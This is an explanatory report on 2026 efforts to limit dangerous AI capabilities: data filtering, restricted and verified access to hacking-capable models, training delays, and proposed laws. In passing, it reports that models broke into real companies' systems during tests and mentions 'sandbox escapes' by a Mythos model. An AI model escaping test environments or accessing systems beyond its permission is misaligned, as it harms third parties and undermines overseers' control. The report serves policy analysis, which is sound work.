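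General progress raised the score by much more than the cuts lowered it. The score rose by 47.7 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have risen without the cuts. Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro much more heavily than K3 across hundreds of kinds of task, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every one. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and trying again after a mistake. A model learns all of these skills from ordinary programming, and filtering that out would have ruined the product.

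The filter's timing probably also limited its effect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the filter could not keep out anything K3 had already learned. K3 was already a capable model. In a separate evaluation, NIST, the US national standards agency, found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability as of June 2026.

The Kimi filter was much less effective than the one in the protein experiment. Removing viral data eliminated almost two-thirds of the protein models' improvement on viruses, while removing security data eliminated about a sixth of Kimi's improvement in hacking. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scales, but it fits the difference between the subjects. A protein model learns little about one virus family from the others, whereas hacking overlaps with a skill that the developer wants to improve.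 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) had listed as an open question whether filtering could limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. The Kimi result suggests that it can limit them slightly.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that it did not want open weights to push the limits of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That rule is coherent, but a model can satisfy it and still be dangerous, because scoring below a rival or an unfiltered version does not put a model under any particular capability threshold. Anyone has been able to download the weights since early November, including people who could never have got access to the closed models.

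### What else the filter removes

Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that rarely gets a security review. By the same argument, the cut also hurts defenders, because those who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable get a model that fails twice as often. The company reported the filter's effect on attacks, but a comparison of how well the two versions find and repair flaws would show whether defenders lost as much as attackers did.

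In biology, the usual measure of a filter's success can overlook harm to useful research. Maiwald and colleagues counted any loss of skill with viral proteins as a success for the filter, and any loss with other proteins as damage. A vaccine researcher would count the loss with viral proteins as damage too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Gryphon's risk study for the funding pause found that some of the most valuable experiments were on dangerous viruses, and some of the most valuable predictions probably are too.

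O'Brien and colleagues also left this gap, because their test of ordinary biology excluded virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the target questions. Excluding them was reasonable if the aim was to measure side effects on unrelated knowledge, but it means the finding of no visible damage does not apply to the students and doctors most likely to notice a loss.

Classifiers add to the problem by removing harmless documents. Shilov and colleagues point out that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer can raise the second figure by flagging fewer documents, but the classifier will then miss more of the hazardous ones.

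Shilov and colleagues tested a way to reduce this tradeoff. During training, they let documents classified as dangerous change only a small, reserved part of the network, which they deleted afterwards. They used the method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the method preserved more general knowledge than filtering did, and it needed about 6 percent more computing. One training run could also produce two models, so a developer could give approved researchers the complete version and everyone else the reduced one.

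Filtering also lets a developer decide, with little outside review, what a model's users can learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments or companies could misuse AI safety methods, warns that the same techniques can suppress any information someone does not want people to have, including historical events. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. Public accounts can still lack detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes removing personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. Moonshot's before-and-after scores are unusually informative, and other developers could publish the same kind of figures without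 revealing dangerous material.

### Information supplied at the time of use

Even a perfect filter controls only what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summaries. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the summaries.

How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a search engine can find the passage, because a person could find it too. That holds for a single fact on a public page, but it is less convincing for a capable agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which is how people increasingly use AI for research. Circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous passages, so the two methods address different weaknesses.

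The information Moonshot supplied in its test may also help explain the Kimi result. The model received the program's source code and a short hint about the flaw, which a real attacker might also have after a flaw becomes public. That was much of what the model needed, and the rest was programming skill.

The same weakness could be useful in a model that stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous biology out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and connect that database only for trusted users. A virologist could then use the model with that knowledge restored, without the company having to train a second model. The company would still have to decide which users to trust, and this would not work for open weights, because the developer can't control what users give the model to read.

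## 2026: withholding access, delaying models and making rules binding

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in a model and control who can use it, or when. Trusted users can then still use an ability that filtering would have removed for everyone. This works only until someone else offers the same ability without restrictions, so its value depends on how long that takes and what defenders do in the meantime.

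### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were to look for and fix flaws in important software.

The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

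The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start.

The software developer Simon Willison accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

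If Schneier was right, withholding the model did little to delay attackers, because they could already use the other models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. That is evidence for Anthropic on a related point, but carrying out an attack is a different task from finding unknown flaws in software, so the test doesn't settle the dispute.

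### Verified users in cybersecurity

In October 2026 Anthropic opened its restricted access to any security team that could qualify. Its public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Verified teams apply for one of three levels with fewer restrictions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports test results for one model, Claude Opus 5.5.

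| Access | Intended use | Test tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Ordinary work | 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | 0 |
| Specialized Access | Testing safety systems, for a small number of organisations | Not reported |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. For these users, the only restriction is Anthropic's decision about whom to trust. A dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account would get the model's full ability, so the company has to keep checking its customers after it admits them.

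The 46 blocked tasks show that Defense Access stops most of what this test measures, but they don't show how many of those tasks a defender might legitimately need. Anthropic said it was still working to reduce how often its public models wrongly block programmers trying to write secure code.

Anthropic's programme, unlike the Federal Select Agent Program, has no basis in law. The company writes its own admission rules, and a team it rejects can't appeal to a regulator. Restricting access also doesn't stop models from getting better at finding flaws. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the newest Mythos model was better at this than its predecessor.

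### Verified users in biology

Less information is public about verified access for biologists. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a third-party guide from mythos.one, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, declines high-risk life-science requests or passes them to another Claude model. Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted researchers.

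A security firm can show an AI company a client's written permission to attack the client's network. Similarly, a virologist could show a Select Agent registration or a biosafety committee's approval, so the company would not have to judge the research itself. This would partly answer Kristian Andersen's complaint that a company can shut down research on its own judgement, but it would not help a scientist who works only on computers and needs neither document.

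In biology, suppliers of genetic material can also check their customers, whichever AI model those customers use. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends that the United States require suppliers to verify customers and screen all orders of synthetic genetic material longer than 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. Existing US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private supplier. A universal requirement would also cover people who use open-weight models.

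### How much time a limit can buy

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models take six to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between about 7 October and 7 November, and no company could then control who used that ability.

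Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, within that period. The timing may be a coincidence, because an average lag does not show that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview.

Defenders need some of the time for repairs. By convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, as Anthropic explained in its first update on Glasswing. If a software maker takes 90 days to write a patch and its users take another 45 to install it, the repair takes 135 days, so defenders have to find the flaw at least that long before the open model is released.

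| Assumption | Open model arrives | Last date to find a flaw and repair it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's lag, repairs take 135 days | 7 October to 7 November | 25 May to 25 June |
| Epoch's lag, repairs take 45 days | 7 October to 7 November | 23 August to 23 September |
| A foreign developer releases two months earlier, repairs take 135 days | 7 August to 7 September | Already too late on 7 April, or 25 April |
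| Lag of three months, repairs take 135 days | 7 July | Already too late on 7 April |

The three-month lag is a realistic possibility. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. He used general benchmark scores, so his estimate doesn't contradict Epoch's longer one for hacking. But a developer that concentrated on hacking might close that gap too.

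Finishing repairs a day sooner helps defenders as much as an extra day of lead, and they can control repair time more easily. If they repair nothing, the limit only delays the same attacks by six or seven months.

The record so far is poor. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Only 202 of the roughly 26,000 findings (0.8 percent) had a confirmed fix, and 9.8 percent had reached the software's maintainers. Epoch estimated that most of the head start had gone by then.

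The ledger probably undercounts repairs, because it cannot include everything that partners found in their own products. The Hacker News reports that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws verified by October, including some from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, were critical or high-severity. There is no matching figure for how many the partners fixed.

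Anthropic itself named verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck when it expanded the project. In October, when it introduced a new programme for defenders, the company admitted that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). AI can also write patches, but the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that these patches can introduce new flaws, so people still have to check them.

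By late September, attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws that Anthropic or its partners were credited with finding, according to a VulnCheck researcher cited by The Hacker News. That could mean that the head start worked, or that most of these flaws were of little use to attackers, who had plenty of others to exploit.

### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the company's next model and described other limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January so that it would have at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions) and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)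 reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said its filters for misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

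The remaining step restricts the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The company calls this an experiment. This restriction is selective, whereas the training delay is closer to a brief general pause at a single company.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much these steps would slow progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately calculated the effect of the waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

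| Step | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks later. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

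The figures are fairly close, but they are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland thinks that model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay.

The six-week delay amounts to two or three days because research continues during it. When training starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period has more effect because it is repeated with each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that this effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

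Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a competitor may gain up to six weeks on Anthropic's next product even though the research that leads to dangerous capabilities has hardly slowed. Investors did not seem worried about losing ground to a competitor. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although other news may have contributed.

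Lifland's estimate also doesn't capture all of the delay's value. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, and six weeks of security work would be worthwhile if it prevented a theft. But in September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing progress so that safety work could keep up. He had hoped to gain an extra year or two, and a 37-day delay is only about a tenth of a year.

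Small delays look even smaller if highly capable AI is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wanted the company to stop. He assumed, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of models remained before AI reached a critical level, and a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

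### Who is bound, and by whom

Anthropic can lift any of these limits when it chooses. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei is sincere, but the conflict of interest remains even if he is.

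The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release, auditing developers or stopping a deployment. A White House accord in 2026 encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators but did not create such a system. The table compares the main rules and proposals that would be binding.

| Rule | Who must comply | Who reviews | Penalty or power | Main gap |
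|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access | Research and testing before release may be exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers of frontier AI | A new regulator in the US Commerce Department | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
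| MONITOR Act, a bill | Developers of frontier AI | A new Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | The approval requirement applies at release, after a company may have used the model internally |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers of frontier AI | A new Commerce Department regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Power to block models and limit how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to third parties | Most measures would start after 18 months |
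| US rule on remote access to chips, in force | Suppliers of advanced AI chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies | The Commerce Department's export-control bureau | Refusal of a licence; penalties under export-control law | Smaller amounts of computing power, and models already released |

#### The European Union

The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed in the summer that break-ins had occurred during tests. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

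Some lawyers argue that the Act cannot apply to this testing, The Next Web reported in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies meant to test their models in closed environments, but the models broke into real companies' systems. The exemption probably applies if the companies' intention decides the matter, but the Commission has a better case if it looks at what the models actually did.

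The exemption is similar to the one for purely computational work in the July 2026 pathogen policy. Both are based on the assumption that the danger begins later, when a product launches or laboratory work starts. This was already wrong for AI models that could cause damage while their developers were testing them.

#### Congress

None of the three US proposals is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December, all would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a company would have to do before the government stepped in.

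Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would place the lightest demands on developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is closest to what P3CO's critics wanted for pathogen research. That requirement alone would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, because the models involved were still being tested. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so it could cover such accidents whether or not the model was on sale.

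The SAFE AI draft has one Republican supporter. Its main weakness is that it would take effect slowly. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until the middle of 2028. By Epoch's estimate, open-weight models could catch up with the closed models' hacking ability two or three times in those 18 months. The forecast of automated AI research in 2027 would also have come true or failed by then.

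The political prospects for legislation are uncertain. CyberScoop reports that the Democratic leader in the House promised in September to make AI regulation a priority if the party won a majority, which it did in November. President Trump, who could veto a bill, told foreign leaders that month that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Amodei's legislative proposal overlaps with these bills. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, and government power to block the training as well as the release of models. Lifland supports giving the government that power. Lifland concedes that officials would make disputed and sometimes mistaken decisions, but argues that it would be worse to let companies weigh the public's risk against their own profit.

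#### Chips

The chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had rented computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

Unlike the others, the rule slows the developers who are catching up instead of the one in front. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. That could lengthen defenders' head start by more than any of Anthropic's delays, though the gain would depend on whether another open-weight developer took Moonshot's place. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence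 bill.

A chip restriction isn't selective, so it slows a Chinese company's work on medicine or translation as much as its work on hacking. It also does nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.

### The case against these limits

Limits on access can keep a tool from people who need it to defend themselves. Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations to use Mythos Preview by the summer, but it wrote of millions of organisations and developers with vulnerable systems. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software is less likely to pass a verification process than a bank with a security department.

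Anthropic replies that not every defender needs the model if someone else repairs the software they use. Its partners include the makers of the main operating systems and browsers, and in October it began offering free security scans to open-source projects. This argument is persuasive for shared software but less so for a hospital's own network, which Apple and Google will not inspect. Verified access helps protect such networks only if small organisations can get it quickly or hire a security firm that already has it.

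Selective access can also concentrate an advantage among companies that are already powerful. Some of Anthropic's launch partners compete with smaller firms that had to wait. Anthropic argues that the partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can reach, so protecting them first protects the most people. That is a reason to start with them, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should choose who comes next. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but six months later it was still deciding on applications itself.

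The objection about rivals applies more to delays than to verified access. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the next dangerous model may come from a company with weaker safeguards. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop altogether, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He prefers short delays that other companies might copy, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He also favours laws that would hold back unsafe models, since a company could then escape a delay by making its model safer.

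Lifland thinks this underestimates the time required. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Amodei says the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States slowed down alone, it would use up that lead long before the safety work was finished, so the group wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the group would have US developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.
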